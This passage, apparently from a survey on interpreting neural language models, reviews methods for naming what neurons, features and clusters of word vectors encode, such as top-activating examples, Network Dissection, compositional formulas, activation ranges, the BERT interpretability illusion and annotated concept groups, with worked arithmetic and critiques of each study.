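Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured the text by the activation of one memory cell at a time. One cell's activation started high on each line and fell with every character. Others switched on inside quotation marks, or became more active as the code was indented further. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could directly pick up dependencies of at most 100 characters. Coloured text shows where a cell is inactive as well as where it is active, but a person can read only part of a corpus this way.

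Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, adapted a method from work on images to list the inputs that most activate each neuron. They ran image captions through a network one word at a time and stored the activations in a table, with a row for each neuron and a column for each word. Sorting a row by activation gave that neuron's "top K contexts", each a word and the few words before it. One neuron's top contexts all concerned home electronics, such as cables and camera parts. Another's combined a vehicle with a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving".

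The contexts that activate a neuron most strongly don't always contain the word that the neuron's information is about. One neuron helped to predict that a word was the object of a preposition, but its top contexts were phrases like "several bunches of" and "with lots of", which end just before the object. Kádár and colleagues concluded that the neuron carries information forward to the next word.

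### "Presidential" among the months

Dalvi and colleagues printed these lists for three neurons of their English–French translation system, which they had trained on United Nations documents:

| Neuron | Name given | Top ten words |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Month | August, July, January, September, October, presidential, April, May, February, December |
| 1960 | Negation | no, No, not, nothing, nor, neither, or, none, whether, appeal |
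| 1590 | Cardinality | 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43, 49 |

Nine of the ten words listed for neuron 1925 are months, but "presidential" ranks sixth, ahead of April, and three months are missing. United Nations documents may often mention presidential elections with their dates, in which case the neuron could be responding to the surrounding words. It could also track something broader than months, such as scheduled events. We can't tell from the list because it shows the words without their sentences.

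Seven of the ten words for neuron 1960 express negation. "Or" and "whether" don't, though they often occur near it, as in "whether or not". The neuron might respond to open alternatives as well as denials, but "appeal" expresses neither. Every item in the third list is a number, but all of them have two digits, so "two-digit number" describes the list as well as "number" does. Choosing between these labels would require checking the neuron's activation on 7 or 1945.

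The procedure used no human labels, but the names still depend on human judgment. The reader infers each name, deciding how general it should be and which words to treat as exceptions.

### Matching units to labelled images

If people label the inputs beforehand, a computer can name what a neuron responds to. David Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for networks that process images in *Network Dissection*. They compiled Broden, a collection of images whose labels show which pixels belong to which concept. They tested each unit, the counterpart of a neuron in these networks, against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

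A unit in an image network has an activation at each location in the image. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the collection. They scaled the unit's map of activations up to the size of the image, marked the pixels where it reached the threshold and compared these with the pixels labelled for each concept. If *M* is the set of marked pixels and *L* the set of labelled ones, the score is

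IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a neuron's activity matches a concept. It is the number of inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. The same formula works whether the inputs are words or sentences. For example, if a neuron is active on 100 inputs, a concept is present in 80, and both are true of 60, then at least one is true of 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. The score falls when the neuron is active without the concept, or when the concept is present and the neuron is inactive.

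A unit gets the label with the highest score, if that score exceeds 0.04. The activation threshold keeps scores low, so this cut-off is stricter than it looks. A unit counts as active at only 0.5% of locations, so its score for a concept that fills 5% of the pixels can't be much above 0.1, even if the unit is never active outside the concept. A concept that fills more than about 12.5% of the pixels can't reach 0.04. The score therefore favours concepts that fill a small share of the collection's pixels.

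To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units for which raters had agreed with a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Early layers mainly detect colours and textures, and Broden has few of either.

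If a unit's concept is missing from the collection, Network Dissection may give the unit a wrong label, since the right one isn't available. It labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person had described the unit as detecting horizontal lines. Like a probe, Network Dissection depends on the list of properties, although it reports the best match from a long list instead of testing one property at a time.

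### Combining labels with "and", "or" and "not"

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed the description to be a logical formula. Their search starts with the single concepts that score best for a neuron. It joins each to another concept with "or", "and" or "and not", keeps the best few formulas, and repeats this up to a maximum length. For one image unit, the search returned "(water or river) and not blue".

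Suppose that the neuron in the example above is active on 100 words, and that 60 of them are among the 80 past-tense verbs in the corpus. It is also active on 25 of the corpus's 30 participles, such as "painted" in "was painted", which have a separate label. Finally, 15 of the 20 past-tense verbs that don't activate it are forms of "be". The scores would then be as follows:

| Formula | Inputs it covers | Covered and active | Covered or active | Score |
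|---|---|---|---|---|
| past tense | 80 | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| past tense or participle | 110 | 85 | 125 | 0.68 |
| (past tense or participle) and not a form of "be" | 95 | 85 | 110 | 0.77 |

Mu and Andreas found that, in a network that classifies photographs of places, the average best score rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, though most of the mismatch remained. Some increase is expected, because a search over longer formulas can always keep the best short one, and with so many concepts available, some additions will fit by chance.

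They also applied the method to a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were particular words and parts of speech in either sentence, and the share of words the two sentences have in common. One neuron was active mainly when the premise mentioned a man and the hypothesis didn't, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". Another was active when the sentences shared many words, and it pushed towards "follows". Neither pattern is a sound reason for the answer, but both often predict it correctly in the training data. The better a formula matched a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active, whereas the image network tended to be more accurate.

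A formula that matches a neuron well can reveal a shortcut that a reader might miss in a list of example inputs. Someone reading the sentence pairs that activate the neuron most could easily see men, dogs and bicycles without noticing that "man" appears in only one sentence of each pair.

### The rest of the activation range

Kádár and colleagues explicitly assumed that high activations indicate importance, but strongly negative activations can be just as informative. Dalvi and colleagues plotted two translation neurons for which this is true. Neuron 1902 takes high positive values on third-person present-tense verbs like "supports" and high negative values on past-tense verbs like "misappropriated". Neuron 1903 is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end, so even its near-zero values are informative. A list of the ten inputs that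 activate each neuron most would show only the present-tense verbs and the ends of sentences.

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can also be atypical of it. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, ran news stories from four labelled topics through the language model Llama-3.2-3B. Neuron 1525 was mainly associated with science and technology, and the stories near its average activation for that topic were about chips and processors. Stories near the upper edge of its range were about the business side of technology, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. Stories near the lower edge mixed technology with sport or world news, and one was about genes and marathon runners. Someone who read only the top examples might well have described the neuron as responding to technology companies. Haider and colleagues illustrate this with only two neurons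 and a few stories for each, but it suggests that typical examples can describe a neuron better than extreme ones.

One remedy is to sample across the whole range of a neuron's activations. Kádár and colleagues had already done something similar to compare two parts of their network. One part was trained to predict images from captions, and the other to predict the next word. They divided each neuron's activations into 20 bins of equal size and measured how much information the bin gave about the word or its grammatical role. The neurons trained to predict the next word were more closely tied to grammatical roles. This measure uses all of a neuron's activations, but it doesn't produce a description of what activates the neuron.

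Recent systems in which a language model writes the description also sample inputs from across the activation range. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoder features in a model that detects AI-written text. For each feature, they sort documents into bins by the feature's highest activation in each document, with a separate bin for documents where it is inactive. They draw ten documents across these bins, cut each to a snippet around the word where the feature is most active, and highlight every word where its activation is more than a tenth of the feature's maximum. The language model reads the snippets, grouped by bin, and writes a description of up to 20 words.

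Weak and inactive examples can show what a description should exclude. For example, if a feature stayed inactive on a document that mentions many months, "months" would be a doubtful description. But ten documents spread over several activation levels leave very few for each level, so the sample may still miss a less common kind of input that activates the feature.

### Neurons with several meanings

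Researchers call neurons that respond to apparently unrelated inputs **polysemantic**. Mu and Andreas described units of their image network with formulas of three concepts each. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% combined at least some unrelated concepts. A single name can't describe such a unit, and a list of its top ten inputs may show only the concept that activates it most.

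Haider and colleagues estimated how common this is by ranking the neurons of GPT-2 separately for each class in a dataset and comparing the top 30%. For positive and negative film reviews, the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, about twice the overlap expected by chance. However, they ranked neurons by activation, and a neuron that is highly active on almost any text would rank high for both classes without encoding either. Both classes are also film reviews, so some shared neurons may respond to writing about films. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the same neurons encode both kinds of sentiment.

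Their more useful finding is that different concepts often occupy different parts of a neuron's range. For each concept, they took the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the neuron's activations and assigned the concept the range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where τ sets how wide the range is. If technology stories had a mean of 2 and business stories a mean of 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, then τ = 2 would give the ranges 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. A description could name both topics and state where each applies. To suppress one topic, Haider and colleagues changed the neuron only when its activation fell in that topic's range. This reduced the damage to other topics by up to 25 percentage points compared with suppressing the whole neuron.

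The ranges overlap least for the neurons that rank highest for a concept, more for middle-ranked neurons, and most for the lowest-ranked ones. In GPT-2, they also overlapped considerably in the early layers and began to separate only around layers 5 and 6. The method still requires labelled inputs, so it can't find a range for a topic that nobody labelled.

Another approach is to give the same neuron or feature several descriptions, as the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) can do. The paper argues that existing methods wrongly assume one concept per neuron. In its comparisons, the new method's descriptions matched neurons' activations better than those of earlier methods. Some advantage is expected, since several descriptions can account for more inputs than one, much as a longer formula can. The paper also scores how well a method captures distinct concepts, which matters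 because rewordings of the same description would add nothing.

Features from sparse autoencoders can also be mixed, although the autoencoders are meant to split mixed neurons into separate features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that the inputs on which a feature is above zero can include several unrelated concepts. It therefore defines a concept by a set of features that are active together, whatever the other features do. For example, one feature might be active on months and presidents, and another on months and weekdays. Neither has a simple name, but the inputs that activate both are months. Separate lists of exemplars for each feature would not reveal that shared concept. This approach differs from that of Mu and Andreas, who combine concepts to describe a single neuron.

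### The same neuron on four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the inputs that most activate a neuron can follow a clear pattern in one corpus and an unrelated one in another. They sorted about 164,000 questions from the website Quora by how strongly each activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences all began with a date, such as that of the Battle of Britain Day in September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

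To see how common this was, the researchers used four corpora with about 625,000 sentences in total: the Quora questions, the novels and two sets of text from Wikipedia. They represented each sentence by the vector of a special marker that BERT places in front of it. Besides single neurons, they tested random directions, which are combinations of all 768 neurons with random weights. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded whether at least three shared a pattern. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or a random sample.

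| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns in the sentences that most activated each neuron were real in that random sentences rarely had them. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, so most of these patterns can't be what the neuron encodes in general. That average may come from only about eight neurons, because the counts for the four corpora add up to 25 sets, with no more than eight from any one corpus.

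Annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT as often as for its neurons. In Network Dissection, by contrast, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotated layer contained the same information, but its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. One likely reason is that each AlexNet unit passes through its own nonlinear function, like the feed-forward neurons that Gurnee and colleagues probed, while BERT's output neurons don't. The tests also differ, since Bau and colleagues counted matches with a fixed list of concepts, while the BERT annotators could record any pattern they noticed.

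Differences between the corpora are part of the explanation. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a BERT sentence vector came from, so the vectors from each corpus occupy their own region. A neuron's top sentences in each corpus are the ones furthest along the neuron's direction within that region, and top sentences from different corpora needn't resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test every interpretation on several corpora.

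*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to this problem in two ways. It studies only neurons that predict a particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. It also draws its examples from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. That is only weak evidence of variety, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron's top examples could still all come from one kind of text. Mixing corpora before sorting doesn't fully solve the problem, because the corpus with the strongest activations can fill the list. Sorting each corpus separately, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, makes differences between them visible.

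Some directions keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences of each of four corpora into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Such a steady change would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. It happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four. If the corpora were independent, the single-corpus rates would imply only about 0.5% in all four, so some neurons track certain words across corpora. But this pattern was most common for quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are", not for topics like songs or battles.

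### Why unrelated directions look meaningful

The different regions explain why the pattern changes between corpora, but not why there is a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that there is one because BERT places similar sentences close together. If one sentence about song lyrics lies far out in some direction, its neighbours probably do too, so similar sentences cluster at the top of the list. The cluster is meaningful, but moving along the neuron's axis need not lead to more and more sentences about songs.

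To test this, they compared how similar a direction's top sentences are to each other with how similar those sentences are to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of similarities overlapped by 0.026 on average when annotators had found a pattern and by 0.010 when they hadn't. The difference is in the expected direction. It is statistically significant overall, but not within either Wikipedia corpus. The overlap is small in both cases, so clustering may explain only some of the patterns.

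Outlier sentences appear on the top-ten lists of many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was on the lists for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and the most distant 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the places on these lists. Someone who read only a few of the lists might conclude that BERT has many neurons for song lyrics. But the illusion persisted even after the most distant 1% or 10% of the sentences were removed, so outliers can't be the main cause.

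These findings are for sentence vectors from BERT's last layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked layers 2 and 7 only informally, but they believe the same thing happens there, and they suggest repeating the study with word vectors. Word lists like the one for neuron 1925 may be more stable, but Dalvi and colleagues took that list from a system trained on a single kind of text.

The annotators themselves were another source of variation. One recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25.

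## People naming what the model has grouped

A probe finds only properties that somebody has labelled, and a list of top-activating inputs describes only one neuron. Researchers can instead group words whose whole vectors lie close together and ask people what the words in each group share.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi and colleagues did this for BERT's last layer and turned the answers into a dataset. They define a concept loosely as a meaningful group of words, such as names of ice-hockey teams or words that begin with "anti". The words may share a meaning, a grammatical role or a spelling pattern. Feldhus and Kopf use much the same definition in their survey.

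### Clustering 210,000 words

Dalvi and colleagues began with 250,000 random sentences from 2018 news, or about 5 million words. Their clustering method compares every pair of word vectors, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so they cut the sample to about 210,000 word occurrences. They did this by dropping closed-class words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. They ran the sentences through BERT-base and recorded the vector of each remaining word at every layer, averaging the pieces of any word that BERT had split.

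The clustering starts with each occurrence as its own group and merges two groups at a time. At each step it picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total spread within groups, a rule known as Ward's criterion. For groups *A* and *B* with *n*_A and *n*_B members and mean vectors *m*_A and *m*_B, the added spread is

Δ = (*n*_A *n*_B / (*n*_A + *n*_B)) ‖*m*_A − *m*_B‖²

The penalty for merging two single words whose vectors are 2 apart is ½ × 4 = 2. For two groups of 100 words whose means are also 2 apart, it is 50 × 4 = 200. The rule is therefore less likely to merge large groups, so some of the boundaries between groups come from the rule and not from gaps in BERT's vectors.

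Dalvi and colleagues stopped merging at 1,000 groups per layer, which gives an average of 210 occurrences per group. The mergers form a tree, in which two groups that would merge directly with each other are siblings.

### Two questions about each group

Because annotation is expensive, people looked only at the last layer, and only at 279 of its 1,000 groups, chosen at random. Three annotators saw each group as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, and could read the sentences the words came from. They answered two questions:

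- Is the cluster meaningful?
- Can the two clusters be combined to form a meaningful group?

The second question was about a group and its sibling, so it applied only to groups that had a sibling. The answer options for both questions were "yes", "no" and "don't know or can't judge".

An annotator who answered "yes" also had to name the group. The list of labels was empty at first. The researchers added labels as the annotators settled on them, and in later rounds an annotator could choose an existing label or write a new one. Each label runs from the general to the specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey". A group can have several labels. In the paper's example, a group of German footballers' first names that all begin their sentences would get separate labels for German origin, football, first names and sentence position. A final consolidation step resolved disagreements.

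### How far the annotators agreed

In the consolidated answers, 243 of the 279 groups (87.1%) count as meaningful, as do 142 of 187 sibling pairs (75.9%) when merged. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because two groups of names can always merge into a larger one.

The annotators produced 174 labels. Of these, 152 concern meaning, 11 the form of words (such as hyphens and capitals), 10 word classes and one position in the sentence. The annotators were instructed to consider meaning first when naming a group, then syntax, then anything else, so it would be risky to infer from these counts that BERT's last layer is organised mainly by meaning.

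Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with **Fleiss' kappa**, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the first question, *P* was 0.917. If about 88% of all answers were "yes", people answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time, so κ would be (0.917 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.61, which matches the reported value. On the second question, the annotators agreed less often (82.1%) but κ was slightly higher (0.64), because the answers were less one-sided, which lowered chance agreement.

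Both values count as "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb, but an appendix shows that they measure each annotator's agreement with the consolidated answer, which the annotators' own answers helped determine. Agreement between the annotators themselves was probably lower. If the consolidated answer was always the majority's and nobody answered "don't know", at most one annotator could have differed from it on any group. Any two annotators would then have disagreed on about 17% of groups, giving a kappa of only about 0.2. This estimate is rough because Dalvi and colleagues don't say how they resolved disagreements.

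Kappa also measures agreement only on the yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show whether two people who both found a group meaningful would have given it the same name.

### Percentages, money and housekeepers

The clearest finds are distinctions that the usual tag sets don't make, such as between decimals used as percentages ("9.6%") and as sums of money ("9.6 billion Euros"). These two groups are siblings, so the vectors of decimals resemble each other more than those of other words, but still differ by use. Other groups separate land animals from sea animals, or contain years from the 1700s and 1800s.

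One group combines words for women, such as "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt", with domestic jobs, such as "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". No standard tag set has a category for this mixture, so comparing BERT with tag sets would not have revealed it. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned from its training text to associate these jobs with women. The group also includes "housekeeping" from a headline about the "good housekeeping" of welfare staff, which has nothing to do with women. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar pattern in names, which BERT groups by ethnic or religious background when the sentence gives no hint of it. They warn that a system for assessing loans should not rely on such groups.

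The group named "feminine roles" could instead be about care, since mothers, grandmothers, nannies and housekeepers all look after homes or children. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing whether "father" and "Grandpa" are also in the group. If they were, "feminine roles" would be the wrong name.

### Matching groups to existing tag sets

Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 last-layer groups with existing categories to see how many of the groups linguists had already named. They used the part-of-speech, semantic, chunking and CCG tags used in probing studies, along with WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words by meaning, and LIWC, a set of word lists that psychologists use. They also checked for shared capitalisation, spelling and sentence position.

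A group matches a category if at least 90% of its words have that label. For example, a group with 92 past-tense verbs out of 100 words matches "past-tense verb". A group with 60 past-tense verbs and 40 verbs in "-ing" matches neither tag, although all of its members are verbs. These are the last-layer results:

| Kind of category | Groups matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
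| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| CCG supertags | 87 |
| Phrase chunks | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word of the sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequence | 20 |
| LIWC | 15 |
| Shared suffix | 5 |

A group can match several kinds of category, so the rows overlap. A group of German towns, for example, would match both "proper noun" and "capitalised".

When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the share of matching groups rose from 30% to 50%. Many groups therefore contain words from one broad class but mix its finer subclasses. One such group contains several forms of the same verbs. Other groups are harder to classify, such as a group of compound words that matched no category but that people could easily describe.

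### The same comparison on seven models

Since this comparison needs no annotators, the same research group could apply it more widely. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, clustered every layer of seven models and matched the groups automatically. For a group *G* and a category *Z*, both taken as sets of distinct words, the rule is

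|*G* ∩ *Z*| / |*G*| ≥ 0.9

(The formula in the paper divides by the size of the category, but the paper's own example divides by the size of the group.) The table gives the percentage of groups that matched any category at all, and the percentage that matched a part of speech, with detailed tags and with broad ones:

| Model | Any category | Part of speech, detailed | Part of speech, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
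| BERT, cased | 47.2 | 13 | 42 |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4 | 16 | 43 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 26 | 53 |
| XLM-R | 72.4 | 24 | 47 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 18 | 43 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 17 | 42 |
| XLNet | 43.6 | 17 | 39 |

The multilingual models match best, but much of their lead comes from spelling. They split words into more and shorter pieces than the English-only models do, and their lower layers group words that share a piece. Up to 48% of groups matched a shared letter sequence, which often has no linguistic meaning. But the multilingual models also match more part-of-speech tags. Sajjad and colleagues speculate that a harder training task makes a model learn more grammar.

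In most of the models, groups in the lower layers tend to share spelling or match WordNet and LIWC, which classify a word the same way wherever it appears. This makes sense because the lowest vectors contain little or no context. Grammatical categories match best around layers 8 to 10. Capitalisation follows the same pattern as grammatical categories, probably because it marks names, since more than 98% of the groups that matched capitalisation consisted of named people, places or organisations.

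Roughly half of the groups in most of these models match no single category. Sajjad and colleagues argue that many of these groups combine several categories, such as country names and the corresponding adjectives. To test this, they counted groups in which two or more part-of-speech tags together cover 90% of the words. With up to three tags allowed, 38% of the groups in cased BERT and 65% in XLM-R meet this threshold. Some of the increase from allowing more tags is automatic, since any group will fit with enough of them. A list of tags may also omit what the words in a group have in common. For example, one unmatched group contains past-tense, present-tense and "-ing" forms of verbs with related meanings, and the three verb tags describe the forms but not the meanings.

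### Combining automatic labels and annotators

*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) combines the two procedures in one piece of software. The software clusters a model's vectors, labels the groups that match a known category, and shows every group to annotators on a web page. Annotators see the word cloud, the sentences and any automatic label, and can look up unfamiliar words on Google. They answer the same two questions as in the BERT study. The automatic labels should save them from having to describe familiar categories such as plural nouns, leaving more time for groups that no tag set describes.

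This saves labour, but it may influence the annotators. A person who sees the label "proper noun" next to a group may accept it without noticing that all the names are Scandinavian. Alam and colleagues don't compare annotations made with and without the automatic labels.

They also used the software on versions of BERT and XLM-R that had been further trained to detect sentiment and hate speech. In the final layers, these models had separated words with negative associations from words with positive ones. A person checking a hate-speech detector could look through such groups for words that shouldn't be there, such as the name of a religion among insults.

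### Extending the labels to a million words

The hand-labelled groups contain relatively few words, so Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to assign new words to them using each word's BERT vector. They had first tried assigning each new word to the group with the nearest mean vector, but this worked poorly because the groups have irregular shapes. The classifier reached a precision of 75% on held-out data. To raise precision, the researchers kept only assignments to which it gave a probability of at least 0.97. They ran it on 2 million more news sentences to produce the **BERT ConceptNet** dataset, which has 997,195 labelled word occurrences.

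With the dataset, researchers can train probes for properties that people found in BERT rather than properties taken from a grammar book. In a first trial, Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by probe weights, a method from their earlier work. They found that 19 neurons were enough to identify Muslim names, while 74 were needed for "person", a general category from the semantic tags. They take this as evidence that some neurons specialise in very fine categories.

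The trial is weak evidence for that. The dataset contains only 106 distinct Muslim names, so a probe could learn them as a short list, whereas "person" covers far more words. The labels also come from a classifier that used BERT's vectors, so another linear classifier trained on the same vectors should find them easily. A fairer test would need people to label the names without using BERT.

### Naming what triggers a feed-forward unit

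People can also name what a single unit responds to. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did this for the feed-forward parts of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For an incoming vector *x*, a feed-forward part computes

FF(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Each unit *i* has a *key* *k*ᵢ and a *value* *v*ᵢ. The closer *x* is to the key's direction, the more of the value the unit adds to the output. The function *f* sets negative results to zero, so a unit whose key doesn't match contributes nothing.

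The researchers sampled 10 units from each layer, for a total of 160 out of 65,536. For each unit, they ran every sentence of the training text through the model and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the unit most. Graduate students in language processing then described the patterns they found in at least three of the 25 and marked each pattern as shallow (such as a shared last word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

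The annotators found at least one pattern for every unit, with an average of 3.6 per unit. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 up. One unit in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

Only one person annotated each unit, so we don't know how far two people would have agreed. (The paper's "agreement rate" compares keys with values.) The one annotation the paper prints in full suggests that a second annotator would have helped. Most of that unit's 25 beginnings end in "press", in senses that include pressing a button and the news media. The annotator applied the pattern "Press/news related" to "The company receives bad press" but not to "At the post-match press", although the next word there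 is surely "conference", which would also make it about the news media.

Geva and colleagues checked the patterns without annotators. For each of 1,600 units, they took the 50 sentence beginnings that activated it most and deleted the first, the last or a random word. Deleting the last word changed the activation most, though this effect was smaller in the upper layers. This fits the finding that units in lower layers often respond to a particular last word, while units in upper layers depend more on the topic.

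### How many groups, and of which words

The number of groups in the BERT study was a matter of judgement. One common way to choose it is to plot the spread within groups against the number of groups and look for a bend, after which adding groups reduces the spread only slightly, but the curve had no such bend. Another is the silhouette score, which measures whether words lie closer to their own group than to the next one, and it was best at 10 groups. Sajjad and colleagues describe in their appendix how they tried values from 200 to 1,600 and settled on 1,000 as a compromise.

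So nothing in the vectors singles out 1,000 as the right number of groups. The trends across layers looked much the same with 600, which is reassuring for claims about layers, but claims about individual groups are less secure. Percentages and sums of money are siblings in the tree, so with few enough groups they would merge into one group of decimals, which an annotator would call "numbers". The tree contains both levels, and the researcher decides which one annotators see.

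Too many groups would also inflate the matches with tag sets, because the groups would be smaller and more likely to match by chance. If 60% of the words are nouns, a group of two random words has a 36% chance of being all nouns, which would count as a match, while a random group of 200 words has almost no chance of reaching 90% nouns. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a group containing only "good" and "great", which would match "adjective" without showing anything about how the model treats adjectives.

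The choice of words matters at least as much. The BERT study kept 210,000 occurrences, about 4% of the sampled text. As described, its filter removes even "walked", which occurs far more than ten times in 5 million words of news. The remaining words are rare, and rare words in news are often names. When Sajjad and colleagues tried a similar filter, they noted that it selected many proper nouns. Their main sample instead kept words that occurred at least ten times and used up to ten occurrences of each. The filter may therefore partly explain the BERT study's many labels for places, surnames and sports teams. It may also partly explain why the two studies' matches with detailed parts of speech in cased BERT differ (30% and 13%), although the lower figure is also an average over all layers.

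### Would other groups look meaningful too?

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators random sets of sentences as a control, and at least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of them. Dalvi and colleagues included no random groups of words as a control, and their instructions include no rule for how many words in a group must fit before it counts as meaningful.

The study of feed-forward units has the same gap. Geva and colleagues argue that a pattern shared by three sentence beginnings would be unlikely by chance. But there are 2,300 ways to pick three items from 25 and only 120 ways to pick three from ten, so chance patterns should be easier to find in their sets of 25 than in Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sets of ten.

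Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) later added the missing control for a related task in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They asked experts to find patterns covering at least four of the 30 words that each unit's value most promotes as the next word. They mixed in lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

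| Share of words that fitted a pattern | Real units | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

The real units clearly do better, but the experts also found patterns in a fair share of the random lists. In the Wikipedia model, all the patterns in the random lists were names, perhaps because names make up so much of that model's vocabulary.

Annotators would probably find far fewer than 87% of the groups meaningful if the words were chosen at random instead of by BERT. Two hundred unrelated words look like a jumble, and nothing in the published examples suggests that annotators were straining to find a link. But BERT's groups would pass this test easily, since grouping words by almost any measure of similarity, even spelling, produces groups that a person can name. A more demanding control would mix in groups made from fastText vectors or from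 a BERT with random weights. If annotators found those equally meaningful and gave them similar names, the names would describe the vocabulary of news, and we would learn little about BERT from them. Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparison with random directions weakened claims about single neurons in a similar way.

### Cost, and whether the model uses the groups

In the 2022 study of feed-forward units, an expert needed an average of 8.5 minutes for one list of 30 words. BERT-base has 13,000 groups, counting 1,000 for each of its 12 layers and the embedding layer. At the same speed, one person would need about 1,800 hours to name them all, and three people who each named every group would need about 5,500 hours in total. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators covered 2% of the groups. Claims about other layers and models therefore rest on automatic matching, which can recognise only categories that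 already have a name.

Annotators may also lack the knowledge needed to recognize some groups. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) mentions linguistic, task-specific, world and geographical knowledge, and uses a language model to write the explanation instead. The experts in the 2022 study had similar trouble with patterns such as villages in Europe near rivers. They probably missed some of these patterns, which would make their counts too low.

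A meaningful group may play no part in the model's predictions, and the same is true of a property that a probe can read. Neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Sajjad and colleagues changed BERT's vectors to see how its predictions would change. One could, for instance, move the vector for "9.6" from the percentage group to the money group and check whether BERT becomes more likely to predict "billion" nearby.

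Feed-forward units are easier to test because each value directly changes the vector from which the model predicts the next word. In the upper layers of the Wikipedia model, the word that a unit's value promoted most was the actual next word in the unit's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. In the 2022 study, raising the weight of only ten units in GPT-2 reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half.

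For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses a group. Calderon and Reichart describe researchers who interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a possible risk factor for suicidal thoughts. The researchers wanted a hypothesis about people, which they could then test without the model.

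## Language models as annotators, with people training or correcting them

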